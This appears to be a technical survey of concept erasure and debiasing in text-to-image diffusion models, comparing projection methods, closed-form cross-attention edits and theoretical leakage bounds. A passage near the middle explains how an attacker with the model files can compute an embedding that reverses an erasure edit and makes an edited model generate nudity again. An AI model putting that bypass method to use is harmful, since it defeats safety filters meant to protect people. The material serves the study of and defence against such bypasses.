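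Those counts are probably too high, because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the audit and counted the better result for each case, and because the detector sometimes responded to fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. In a new test on one edited model, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures and in none of 48 controls. The audit also supplies information from the original model, so it can't show how much the edited model had retained. It does show that a concept's absence from ordinary outputs is weak evidence that the model can no longer draw it.

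### When independence is close to the right aim

The case for erasure is stronger when people want to balance an attribute rather than remove it from images, because balancing it calls for independence. For example, they may want the gender of the person drawn not to depend on the word "doctor".

Even here, guarding the embedding against gender is not quite the right condition, because perfect guarding would also apply to explicit requests. "A female doctor" would then produce women no more often than "a male doctor". *BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires an even split when the prompt doesn't mention gender and the requested gender when it does.

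Independence doesn't produce the even split either. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) explains that Concept Algebra uses "person" as its target when it corrects gender bias in images of an occupation. If the model draws mostly men for "a person", a perfect correction would give every occupation that same male majority. Using "female person" and "male person" as targets reduced the gender bias further, but it also changed more of the features that should have stayed the same.

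Lin and colleagues point out that a caption can avoid gender by saying "a person", whereas they expect a picture of a person to show one gender or the other. Removing the gender directions from the embedding may weaken the model's preference and still leave one gender ahead. They therefore add a second term when choosing their matrix P. If a neutral prompt produces too many women, they minimise

‖P − P_⊥‖² + λ‖P Z_f − Z_m‖²

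where P_⊥ is the projection that removes the gender directions, and Z_f and Z_m contain the embeddings of prompts about women and men. The first term keeps P close to the projection. The second pulls the women's embeddings towards the men's, and λ controls how hard. On one version of FLUX.1, projection alone lowered the skew only from 93.2 to 92.1 per cent, while adding the second term brought it down to 67.8.

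## What happened when linear erasure was tried on image generators?

Researchers have mostly used linear erasure on image generators to try to even out the numbers of men and women drawn in different occupations. Projecting gender directions out of the prompt embedding changed those numbers only slightly. The same operation worked much better for removing painters' styles and types of objects.

No published trial seems to have applied LEACE to a generator's prompt embeddings and then counted the pictures that show the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues came close when they ran LEACE on the outputs of SDXL's cross-attention layers, but they measured how much the pictures resembled a horse rather than how often a horse appeared. The evidence therefore comes mainly from related methods: INLP, SAL, Fair PCA and projections fitted to pairs of prompts.

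### How to read skew

In trials on gender, researchers usually report skew, which is the share of a neutral prompt's pictures that show the more common gender, averaged over prompts. A detector classifies each picture as a man or a woman. The detector is often BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images. Researchers ask it whether the person looks male or female, so even an ambiguous face counts as one or the other.

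A perfectly balanced generator doesn't score 50. If each picture is equally likely to show a man or a woman, ten pictures split five and five only a quarter of the time, and every other split counts as skew. For an even number of pictures per prompt, the expected score of such a generator is

50 + 50 × (probability of an exact tie)

which is about 62 for 10 pictures and 54 for 100. A score of 62 can therefore mean perfect balance in one trial and a clear majority in another.

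Skew also measures evenness, not independence, so a high skew after erasure doesn't prove that the erasure failed.

Prompts that specify a man or a woman are a better test of that. Suppose half specify each, and a generator draws men in a fraction m of its pictures whichever is specified. It gets the gender wrong for 1 − m of the prompts for men and m of the prompts for women, which averages one half. We would therefore expect a mismatch rate near 50 per cent if gender no longer passed from the prompt to the picture, while a rate near zero means that it still does.

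Some papers report other scores that can be converted to skew. Statistical parity (SP) is the distance between the observed gender shares and an even split. When SP and skew are both in per cent, skew is 50 + SP/√2. Another score, fairness (F), runs from 0 to 1, and skew is 100 − 50F. The figures below use these conversions.

### Projection alone hardly changes the balance

An early attempt came from Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. For image classifiers they used an orthogonal projection followed by a correction, which they fitted to pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". For image generation they dropped the projection, because they wanted to balance the gender information and not eliminate it. The remaining matrix is

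P = (I + λM)⁻¹

where M is the average of (z_m − z_f)(z_m − z_f)ᵀ over the pairs, and z_m and z_f are the embeddings of the male and female prompts. If the prompts in a pair differ along one common direction by a distance s, the matrix shrinks that difference by a factor of 1 + λs². It never removes it completely.

They fitted the matrix to 80 occupations and tested it in Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 20 others, generating 100 pictures for each. The average distance between the male and female prompts for the new occupations fell by 70 per cent, from 0.54 to 0.16, but the skew fell only from 79.1 to 75.0. When people labelled a smaller set of pictures, the skew fell from 83.4 to 76.3.

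If all occupations shared a single gender direction, the formula would have shrunk the distance between male and female prompts more than 150-fold at the λ of 500 used in the test. The distance actually shrank about fourfold on the training occupations, so the difference between a male and a female prompt must point in partly different directions for different occupations. Wang and Specia (2024) later tried the method in *MoESD* and found cases where it produced only male faces.

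Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, used INLP to find the directions. Their method, SPD, projects out five of them and then adds back a constant, the average position along those directions of examples whose gender a classifier found hard to judge. Because every embedding gets the same constant, this step can't restore any difference between men and women.

Zhao and colleagues generated 10 pictures for each of 83 occupations. SPD lowered the skew from 83.25 to 78.66 on SDXL and from 84.94 to 81.20 on CoDi, a model that generates several kinds of media. The drop on SDXL amounts to 38 pictures out of 830. Chance alone would move this average by about one point, so the effect is probably real, but SDXL's skew is still far closer to its starting value than to 62, which would indicate balance.

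The full linear guarantee probably did not hold. Zhao and colleagues tested SPD's erasure on FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by gender. After SPD erased five directions, a linear probe still predicted gender from the CLIP image embeddings with 67.7 per cent accuracy, down from 94.7. After ten, accuracy was 59.3 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. SDXL takes prompt embeddings as input, not embeddings of photographs, so these results only suggest how much gender information remained in its input.

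They also suggest that removing more directions can erase information about other attributes. Removing ten directions for gender left the race probe's score almost unchanged, but removing ten for age lowered the gender probe's score to 55.5 per cent, which was lower than when the ten gender directions were removed. Zhao and colleagues chose five as a compromise between removing bias and keeping the embeddings useful.

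The effect was smaller still on two versions of FLUX.1. In the trial mentioned in the previous section, Lin and colleagues found gender directions from pairs of prompts covering 90 occupations and generated 100 pictures for each of ten test occupations. Projection lowered the skew from 93.2 to 92.1 on FLUX.1-dev and from 98.5 to 97.1 on the faster FLUX.1-schnell. These drops amount to 11 and 14 pictures in 1,000, small enough to be due to chance. A projection in the style of Chuang and colleagues did no better, scoring 92.3 on FLUX.1-dev and 98.7 on FLUX.1-schnell.

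The closest substitute for a test of LEACE on prompt embeddings is in *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which included SAL as a baseline in Stable Diffusion 3, with 100 test occupations and 12 pictures per prompt. SAL gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE if it removes every direction that covaries with gender. It lowered the skew score from 91.7 to 89.2, while image quality and the match to the prompt stayed about the same. The drop is larger than the measured variation between random seeds, but balanced pictures would score about 61.

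### Did the projections erase gender at all?

Lin and colleagues' point that a picture of a person has to show some gender explains why projection need not produce an even split, but not why almost nothing changed. The results for explicit prompts suggest a simpler reason, which is that projection left some information about gender in the denoiser's input. After projection alone, both FLUX models had a mismatch rate of 0 per cent when the prompt asked for a man or a woman. The rate would have been about 50 per cent if projection had removed all of that information. What remained may have been along directions that the projection missed or in nonlinear features.

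SPD can't have made the generator's input independent of gender either. On SDXL, the mismatch rate for explicit prompts fell from 2.35 per cent to 0.78 per cent after the erasure, so the generator followed requests for a gender slightly better than before, which is what users want.

Two other methods in the same trial came much closer to making the images independent of the gender in the prompt. DeAR trains a small network to hide gender from a classifier. With DeAR, SDXL drew the wrong gender for 89 per cent of the requests for one gender and none of the requests for the other, while the skew on neutral prompts rose to 99.9. The model was drawing nearly everyone as the same gender, whatever the prompt said. Prompt-Debias, which adds learned tokens to the prompt, had a mismatch rate of 42.5 per cent and left the skew almost unchanged at 82.8. Neither method is a linear eraser, but both support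 the theoretical point that a generator's images can be largely independent of the gender in the prompt and still show one gender most of the time.

A more destructive projection may have produced the same combination in Stable Diffusion 2.1. In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a projection that removes the plane containing the embeddings of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They point out that this plane represents the occupation as well as the gender. The projection lowered the skew over 34 occupations from 83.9 to 78.0, but the score for how well pictures matched explicit prompts fell from 32.8 to 19.7.

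Three people also checked the pictures from the five explicit prompts with the worst match. They judged that 53.4 per cent showed the requested gender, compared with 75.4 per cent for the unedited model. The lower figure is close to chance, as expected if the request had little effect. However, there were only five prompts, chosen for their poor match, and that poor match suggests general damage as well as the loss of gender.

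Lian and colleagues' own method partly removes a single direction, the one in which the two prompts differ. By their formula, it keeps about 38 per cent of the gender component when that component is a small part of the embedding. Its skew was 78.1, almost the same as for the full projection, so removing more information about gender didn't bring the generator any closer to balance. However, 74.6 per cent of the method's pictures in the human check showed the right gender.

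### The larger gains come from adding gender back

The methods that came closest to an even split do something besides projection. Lin and colleagues add a second term that pulls one gender's embeddings towards the other's. With it, the skew fell to 60.4 on FLUX.1-schnell and 67.8 on FLUX.1-dev, where perfect balance would be 54. Occupations stereotyped as female were harder to correct on FLUX.1-dev, with a skew of 74.8 compared with 60.8 for those stereotyped as male. The mismatch rate on explicit prompts was only 0.2 per cent, so this method didn't work by hiding gender from the denoiser either.

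FairImagen, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, comes second in Lin and colleagues' comparison, with scores of 72.5 and 64.6. In its authors' own tests on Stable Diffusion 3, it lowered the skew from 91.7 to 72.0. It has two main parts:

1. It fits Fair PCA to the pooled embeddings of prompts labelled with gender, then applies the resulting projection to both the pooled embedding and every token embedding.
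2. It adds noise to the pooled embedding along the gender direction, with a size drawn from how far the embeddings of real male or female prompts lie along it.

The second part matters a lot. In a separate test of its components, the full method scored about 77. It scored about 93 with the noise but no projection, about 92 with the projection and noise in arbitrary directions, and about 88 with the projection and a fixed shift along the gender direction. So the method did little without the projection or with noise in arbitrary directions. The test didn't include the projection without any noise, so it can't show exactly how much each part contributed.

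A plausible explanation is that the projection weakens the gender that the occupation suggests and the noise then adds one at random, so the embedding that reaches the denoiser again carries a gender, but one less related to the occupation. This would be closer to randomly adding "man" or "woman" to the prompt than to erasing gender. FairPrompt, a baseline that adds genders to the prompts in equal numbers, scored 63.4, better than FairImagen's 72.0.

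Fu and colleagues also generated pictures of firefighters while pushing the embeddings by different amounts along the gender direction. Negative pushes gave mostly men and large positive pushes gave mostly women, but the switch didn't happen at zero. They attribute this to a male majority in the prompts used to fit the projection, which leaves embeddings on the male side even with no push. So even if an eraser moves all the embeddings to the same point along this direction, the choice of point affects which gender appears.

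Projection may also change pictures in ways that skew doesn't measure. Without the noise, FairImagen produced a clean-shaven firefighter who looked unusually neutral; with the noise, it produced a bearded one. This is only one pair of pictures, but if projection tends to make faces more ambiguous, a detector that can only label them "male" or "female" will miss most of the effect. Lin and colleagues' claim that a picture must show some gender would then hold partly because the detector allows no other answer.

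FairImagen left some gender associations intact and still drew mostly men for "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". Fu and colleagues consider this a strength because users expect men for these prompts. The result also shows that the edited embeddings still contain enough information for the generator to assign these people a gender.

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which lowers skew without projection. It uses a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. For each occupation, the method computes the difference between the average lists for men and for women, then shifts the embedding of the job word against that difference. The paper reports that this reduced SDXL's skew by more than 6 per cent in a test with 83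 occupations and 10 pictures each.

For an occupation with a precomputed direction, the shift is the same whether the prompt mentions a man or a woman. The two embeddings stay as far apart as before, so a probe refitted to that occupation could separate them just as well, even though the pictures became more balanced.

### Where projection does work

Projection has a better record when the aim is to stop a concept from appearing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, tested it on artistic styles and objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, SAFER, has four steps:

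1. Start from a reference picture, such as a painting by Van Gogh, and train an embedding for an invented word until prompts containing that word reproduce the style.
2. Put the word into many different prompts and find the direction that these prompts' embeddings share most strongly, using a singular value decomposition.
3. Project that direction out, and build the projection into the weights of the cross-attention layers.
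4. Repeat with other reference pictures, because Van Gogh painted in more than one manner.

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the denoiser frozen and removed one direction at a time. Removing the strongest direction took Van Gogh's style out of the example pictures but kept their subjects, whereas removing the second or a later direction instead left much of the style in place.

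The full method also did well on the paper's numerical measure, the average similarity between each generated picture and the most similar real painting by the artist. It fell from 0.89 to 0.30 for Van Gogh, from 0.71 to 0.33 for Picasso and from 0.69 to 0.40 for Monet. Van Gogh's style also disappeared when the prompt was "Starry Night" without the painter's name, where several rival methods failed.

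Chen and colleagues erased each of ten object classes, such as airplanes and cats, in turn and generated 200 pictures from the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name. CLIP recognised the erased class in 98.6 per cent of pictures before erasure and 8.2 per cent after, about the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. When the prompt used synonyms such as "jet" and "aircraft", recognition fell from 83.6 to 8.0 per cent.

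These results are much stronger than those for gender, probably mostly because the aims differ. When projection removes a concept from a prompt, the generator produces what it normally would without that information. Its usual painting of a village is rarely in Van Gogh's style, so the style mostly disappears once the request for it is removed. Removing the gender implied by a prompt still often results in a picture of a man, because that is often what the generator produces for a person of unspecified gender.

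SAFER isn't evidence for the linear guarantee, though. It uses only prompts that contain the concept, so nothing ensures that prompts with and without the concept end up with equal means. The direction it removes is whatever the prompts it uses have in common, which may include much more than the style, as a further experiment suggests. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the component along this direction instead of removing it, images from plain prompts for a sunflower and a village gradually took on Van Gogh's style. This can only work if prompts that name no painter already have some component along the direction.

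Removing a shared direction would also explain the side effects. Removing Van Gogh's style reduced similarity to other artists' work from 0.68 to 0.48 when the prompts asked for those artists. Removing cats reduced CLIP's recognition of the nine other classes from 98.6 to 86.4 per cent. A detector can also fail to find a cat because the image is garbled, so a low recognition score for cats isn't enough to establish a clean removal.

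### Does probe accuracy predict what the generator draws?

The gender in an unedited prompt embedding partly predicts the gender in the pictures. Wang and Specia used Chuang and colleagues' matrix to measure whether an occupation's embedding leans male or female. The result matched the majority gender in Stable Diffusion's pictures for 79 per cent of occupations. That figure may be slightly too high, because they used the same picture counts to choose the measure's settings.

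After an edit, the connection is much weaker. The table sets measures of the gender information in embeddings beside the skew of the pictures.

| Trial | Measure of gender information | Before | After | Skew before | Skew after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | distance between male and female prompts | 0.54 | 0.16 | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, SFID on SDXL | linear probe accuracy on photographs | 94.7% | 94.0% | 83.3 | 81.6 |
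| Zhao and colleagues, SPD on SDXL | linear probe accuracy on photographs | 94.7% | 67.7% | 83.3 | 78.7 |

SFID is an older method that overwrites the 100 numbers in an embedding that are most useful for predicting gender. It hardly affected the probe, yet its improvement was more than a third as large as SPD's on SDXL and more than half as large on CoDi. Some of that may be chance, since SFID's gain on SDXL is less than two points. SPD removed about 60 per cent of the probe's advantage over guessing, but moved SDXL's skew only about a fifth of the way from its original value to 62, the value for a balanced generator.

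On this evidence, a lower probe score does not reliably predict how much the pictures will change. Wu and colleagues' shift improved the gender balance of the pictures without bringing male and female prompts for the same job closer together, and FairImagen improved it further by putting gender back into the embedding. In Gaintseva and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier could detect horses again once the edit went past the point of guardedness, but horses kept fading from the pictures.

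The comparison is still rough because none of these trials measured both quantities on the same embeddings. A proper test would fit LEACE to the token embeddings that the denoiser receives and vary the strength of the edit. At each strength, it would record the accuracy of linear and nonlinear probes on new prompts, the mismatch rate for explicit requests, and the skew for neutral ones. If the linear probe's accuracy fell to chance while the mismatch rate stayed near zero, the denoiser would have to be using gender information in a way the linear guarantee doesn't cover.

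## Do exact edits to the generator's weights guarantee more?

LEACE constrains averages over many prompts. Other methods set what the generator computes for a chosen list of prompts by changing the matrices W_K and W_V, which turn token embeddings into keys and values. Such an edit can guarantee more than LEACE does for the prompts on the list, but very little for any other prompt.

### Least squares on a list of prompts

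Gandikota and colleagues' Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, starts from two lists. The first pairs each target embedding cᵢ, such as that of an artist's name, with a replacement cᵢ*, such as that of "art". For nudity, the replacement is an empty prompt. The second list contains embeddings cⱼ whose outputs should stay the same. If W₀ is the original key or value matrix, UCE looks for the matrix W that minimises

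Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when targets produce the outputs of their replacements, and the second when the kept concepts produce their old outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = W₀ (Σᵢ cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

so the edit takes less than a minute and needs no training.

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that adding a third term, λ‖W − W₀‖², to the objective guarantees an inverse even when they don't. The term penalises changes to the matrix and adds λI to both brackets. But W is then a compromise between three terms and generally doesn't fully minimise any of them.

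The invented example below has one target, "Van Gogh", and one kept concept, "Monet". W₀ is the identity matrix, so each original output equals its embedding. The replacement output is (0, 0). In the UCE column, the kept list and the penalty each have a weight of 0.1, as in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

| Prompt | List | Original output | After UCE | After an exact edit |
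|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | target | (1, 0) | (0.11, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Monet | kept | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.27, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Starry Night | neither | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.18, 0.28) | (0.21, 0.28) |

UCE leaves a little of Van Gogh and cuts Monet's first number in the table by more than half. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. With a single target, UCE moves every output along the same line, by an amount that depends on a weighted similarity between the embedding and the target. They prove that if a kept concept's similarity to the target is at least r times the target's similarity to itself, the kept concept's output changes at least r times as much as the target's. In the table, Monet's output moves 37 per cent as far as Van Gogh's.

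These errors add up as the list of erased concepts grows. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 of 1,000 artists and kept the rest, a CLIP score measuring how well pictures matched ordinary captions fell only from 31.3 to 30.1. When they erased 500, it fell to 21.1.

### Two projections that make the edit exact

Zhang and colleagues replace the compromise with an exact constraint. Their method has three steps:

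1. Choose the replacement. Take the embeddings of some harmless concepts as the columns of a matrix S, and project the target c onto the space they span: c* = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc, where ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. This keeps what the target shares with the harmless concepts, which generally makes the edit smaller. The step is optional, and a user can simply pick a replacement, as in UCE.
2. Restrict the change. Allow only changes ΔW = W − W₀ that send every kept embedding to zero. These have the form ΔW = ZU₂ᵀ, where the columns of U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all directions perpendicular to the kept embeddings.
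3. Solve for Z. Write x = U₂ᵀc for the part of the target that lies in those directions. The smallest solution gives

ΔW = W₀(c* − c) xᵀU₂ᵀ / ‖x‖²

Multiplying ΔW by c gives W₀(c* − c), because xᵀU₂ᵀc = ‖x‖². So the new output for the target is exactly W₀c*. Multiplying ΔW by a kept embedding gives zero. In the example, the only direction perpendicular to Monet is (0.8, −0.6), so x = 0.8 and the new matrix is [[0, 0.75], [0, 1]]. This matrix produced the last column of the table.

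The paper's preservation theorem covers the whole span of the kept list, because if the outputs for two embeddings stay the same, so does the output for any weighted sum of them. The method therefore can't erase a target that is a weighted sum of kept embeddings, since x, the part of the target orthogonal to that span, is zero. If the target is close to such a sum, x is small and the edit is large, because the size of ΔW is proportional to 1/‖x‖. With a single kept concept at 10 degrees to the target, the outputs for some embeddings of the same length would change 5.8 times as much as the target's output.

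For long lists, Zhang and colleagues protect only the k strongest directions among the kept embeddings. They prove that a kept output then changes by at most ‖Z‖σₖ₊₁, where σₖ₊₁ measures the strength of the first direction left out. Under a condition on the targets, another theorem guarantees that each target's output moves at least a minimum distance, but not that it reaches its replacement.

### Results on named objects and painters

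Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one at a time. An image classifier, ResNet-50, recognised the target in 85.9 per cent of pictures before erasure, 7.8 per cent after UCE and 0.8 per cent after double projections. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 6.7 points with UCE and 2.4 with double projections. It fell by 19.5 and 32.5 points with two slower methods, which fine-tune or prune the model.

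Most of the difference in erasure between UCE and double projections comes from two objects. After UCE, the classifier still recognised golf balls in 56 per cent of pictures and cassette players in 12 per cent. For the other eight objects, the average recognition rate was 1.3 per cent after UCE and 0.8 per cent after double projections. UCE edits only the last token of a name, so it may have redirected "ball" while "golf" still produced golf balls.

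For five painters, a CLIP-based measure of how often the style was still recognisable fell from 79.5 per cent to 14.5 with UCE and 11.7 with double projections. The two methods differed more on FLUX, where recognition of the erased objects fell from 90.6 per cent to 23.9 with UCE and 1.0 with double projections. Accuracy on other objects fell by 2.2 points with UCE and 0.6 with double projections. UCE left 63 per cent of churches recognisable on FLUX even though "church" is a single word, so multi-word names can't fully explain why UCE erased less.

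Other objects suffered even though the kept outputs are exactly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues point out that the text encoder adds information about each token's position and mixes tokens together, so the embedding of "church" inside a sentence differs slightly from the one on the list. On FLUX they instead edited the encoder's first layer, before the position information is added and the tokens are mixed. That makes the edit exact for a word wherever it appears in a sentence, but the guarantee then covers only that layer's output, which still passes through the rest of the text encoder before it affects the picture.

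### Null-space and value-space variants

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same constraint and shows that a long list of concepts to keep can leave no room for the edit. If each embedding has d numbers, the number of directions left for editing is d minus the rank of the kept concepts' embeddings. Stable Diffusion 1.4's embeddings have 768 numbers, so keeping 768 independent concepts would leave no directions. SPEED drops concepts from the list that the erasure would barely affect, adds variations of the rest, and holds the outputs for the start-of-prompt marker and the empty prompt exactly fixed.

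Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once. With their method, a detector recognised the celebrities they wanted to keep in 85.5 per cent of pictures, down from 89.7 per cent before erasure. With UCE, it recognised them in only 20.9 per cent. UCE erased its targets slightly better (0 per cent recognised, against 5.9), but the match between pictures and ordinary captions fell by about half, so UCE had largely broken the model.

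Repeated editing is another difficulty. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) notes that the null-space guarantee covers only the span of a finite list of concepts to keep, and that noise accumulates over successive edits.

Value-space methods edit the values during generation and leave the weights unchanged. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdaVD, which removes from each value its component along the target's value at the same token position. This projection applies to every prompt, listed or not, but it removes only one direction at each position and doesn't change the keys. To protect other concepts, the full method removes less from values that don't resemble the target, so even that one direction isn't completely removed.

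*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) presents CARE, which tilts the removed direction away from what the target shares with a few kept concepts. If the tilt is too strong, the target isn't erased. When CARE was used to erase Bruce Lee with the strongest protection for kept concepts, the images had a CLIP score of 30.0 for his name, close to the unedited model's. A weaker setting lowered the score to 17.2.

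Saha and colleagues make the removed directions exactly perpendicular to the kept ones. They then search for embeddings that bring the concept back, and remove only the part of each that lies outside the kept directions. An embedding that brings the concept back but lies within the kept directions would therefore not be removed.

### A paraphrase keeps part of its output

"Starry Night" is on neither list in the table, and its embedding lies at 16 degrees to Van Gogh's. The exact edit reduces Van Gogh to zero but leaves "Starry Night" with 35 per cent of its original length, partly because the edit also protects Monet. With no kept list, the edit would remove only the first number and leave (0, 0.28), or 28 per cent. In that case, an embedding at an angle θ to the target keeps sin θ of its length, which is half at 30 degrees.

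In two dimensions, the remainder of "Starry Night" has to point towards Monet. A real embedding has hundreds of directions that neither list covers, and the denoiser may recover Van Gogh's style from some of them. The phrase is also a realistic test, because it brought the style back after erasure with several of the methods that Chen and colleagues compared with SAFER.

An attacker can also calculate an embedding that undoes the edit. UCE's solution has the form W = W₀M, and M depends only on the lists and their weights. If those are the same for every layer, editing all the matrices has the same effect as multiplying the token embeddings by M and leaving the layers alone. If M has an inverse, the embedding M⁻¹c restores every original key and value of the target. In the UCE column of the table, this embedding is Van Gogh's scaled up to about (9.2, 0).

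The exact edit in the table has no inverse, so nothing can restore the output (1, 0). But an exact edit usually has an inverse if the replacement is nonzero and outside the span of the kept list.

Gong and colleagues showed that this works on a real model. They searched for the embedding c′ whose keys and values in the edited model come closest to the original ones for "nudity":

c′ = (Σ WₙₑwᵀWₙₑw)⁻¹ (Σ WₙₑwᵀWₒₗd) c

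where the sums run over the key and value matrices. Given c′ in place of a prompt, the UCE-edited model drew nudes again. Typed text can't produce every embedding, but anyone who has the model's files can supply one directly.

The RECE method adds c′ to the target list, edits again and repeats. Erasing c′ directly damaged unrelated pictures, so RECE also penalises the length of c′. Over 4,703 prompts, the number of nude body parts detected fell from 186 with UCE to 66 with RECE. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) also searches for ways around the edit, then adds the directions it finds to the formula. Both methods extend the target list, but the edit is still exact only for the targets on it.

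### The same algebra as LEACE with different vectors

Because M acts on embeddings, we can compare it directly with an eraser's matrix A. LEACE requires Au = 0, where u is the covariance between the embedding and the concept. An exact edit is sure to satisfy its constraints if Mc = c* and Mcⱼ = cⱼ. If we use u as the target, zero as the replacement and no kept list, the smallest exact edit is

M = I − uuᵀ/‖u‖²

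which is Mean Projection. If we also put the covariance with some useful attribute on the kept list, the constraints become those of SPLINCE.

The vector u summarises a labelled distribution of prompts, so LEACE's guarantee depends on that distribution and doesn't apply to any single prompt. The vector c is the embedding of one token in one prompt. The guarantee for c has no sampling error and doesn't change if users start asking for different things, but it doesn't cover averages over prompts. Suppose half the requests for Van Gogh's style use his name and half say "Starry Night". After the exact edit, their mean output is about (0.11, 0.14), while Monet's is still (0.6, 0.8), so a linear classifier can still tell the painters apart.

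An exact edit can guarantee that, for a listed prompt, the edited model generates exactly the image the original would have generated for a replacement prompt from the same seed. LEACE gives no such guarantee for any prompt. The guarantee holds in Stable Diffusion 1.4 if the edit gives every token of the listed prompt the keys and values of the matching token in the replacement prompt, and leaves those of the empty prompt unchanged. This is because the prompt affects that model's denoiser only through keys and values.

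UCE doesn't meet this condition, because it matches only the last token of a name. Other tokens, including the end-of-prompt marker, can still carry the concept. In *ACE*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn that cross-attention mixes whatever remains of an erased concept with the rest of the prompt again. They add another projection to reduce this, but it is also a linear constraint on listed embeddings, applied before the softmax combines the tokens.

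Even if an edit makes a target prompt match its replacement perfectly, the generator will still draw the concept as often as it does for the replacement, and that rate may not be zero. Zhang and colleagues define erasure as a limit δ on the probability that the generator draws the concept from any target prompt, but their theorems cover only the outputs of a matrix, and none gives a value for δ.

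## Would protection against nonlinear classifiers be enough?

Linear guardedness can fail once the denoiser processes the embedding nonlinearly, but full independence holds after any processing. Several erasers are designed to achieve independence, but in practice they only approximate it, so it matters how much a small remaining dependence can affect the pictures.

### What independence would guarantee

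If the erased embedding r(h) is independent of Z, then by the data processing inequality the picture is too, because the seed is independent of the prompt.

For approximate independence, we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. Let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of r(h) for prompts with and without the concept. For every event E in the finished picture,

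|P(E | Z = 1) − P(E | Z = 0)| ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

To see why, let g(x) be the share of seeds for which the erased embedding x produces a picture in E. The left side is the difference between the average of g under P₁ and its average under P₀. Since g always lies between 0 and 1, the averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance. If that distance is 0.02, the draw rates of the two groups differ by at most 2 percentage points. (Within a single profession the gap can be larger, because of conditional leakage.)

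When the two groups are equally common, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + ½TV, so a distance of 0.02 corresponds to 51 per cent. There is also a bound in terms of the mutual information I between r(h) and Z, measured in bits:

TV ≤ √(2 ln 2 · I)

A hundredth of a bit therefore still allows draw rates almost 12 points apart.

The distance is hard to measure. A trained probe is at most as accurate as the best possible classifier, so its score gives only a lower limit on the distance, and the guarantee requires an upper limit. For example, a score of 57 per cent shows that the distance is at least 0.14, while a score of 50 per cent is consistent with any distance from 0 to 1.

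### When embeddings almost coincide

Total variation also ignores how close the embeddings are to each other. Suppose an eraser moves every prompt about a woman to 0.001 and every prompt about a man to 0. A classifier can still separate the two groups perfectly, so the total variation distance is 1, although a denoiser would probably treat the two values alike.

The Wasserstein distance, W, takes closeness into account. It is the smallest average distance by which we would have to move the embeddings of one group to obtain the distribution of the other, which is 0.001 here. To use it, we need to know how sharply the generator can respond to a change in the embedding. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if changing its input by a distance δ never changes its output by more than Lδ. If g is Lipschitz with constant L, then

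|P(E | Z = 1) − P(E | Z = 0)| ≤ L · W(P₁, P₀)

The proof pairs embeddings from the two groups so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. Within each pair, the values of g differ by at most L times the distance between the two embeddings, and averaging over the pairs gives the bound.

In practice, g depends on the whole generator and a detector. If the generator has the constant L_G for every fixed seed and the detector's score has the constant L_φ, then the average scores of the two groups differ by at most L_φ L_G W. A yes-or-no verdict jumps at a threshold t, so a bound on draw rates also needs a margin η:

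P(score ≥ t | Z = 1) ≤ P(score ≥ t − η | Z = 0) + L_φ L_G W / η

Useful values of L_G are hard to prove for a denoiser. The standard method multiplies the worst-case constants of successive operations, and a denoiser runs dozens of times. Suppose a difference between two noisy grids can grow by half at each step, and the prompts add a further difference of at most b each time. After 50 steps, the bound is about 1.3 billion times b. Real pictures would differ far less, but the bound assumes the worst case at every step. Attention layers also have no constant that holds for all inputs, because a small change in a key shifts weight from one value to another, and the effect grows with the distance between the values.

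Even the best possible constant can't be very small, because a generator has to respond to prompts. If replacing "a man" with "a woman" moves the embedding by one unit and raises the share of images showing a woman from 0 to 100 per cent, then L is at least 1. To guarantee that the two groups' draw rates differ by at most one percentage point, the eraser would have to bring their embeddings within a hundredth of a unit of each other, on average.

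### Kernelized erasure

One early attempt at nonlinear erasure used kernels. A kernel is a similarity score for two embeddings that equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, one computed from each embedding. For embeddings of two numbers, the degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to six features, including the product of the two numbers. If gender depends on whether the numbers have the same sign, as in an earlier example, the sign of this product reveals gender, and a linear eraser applied to the features can remove the product.

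Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, built an eraser on this idea:

1. Compute an approximate list of 1,024 features for each embedding.
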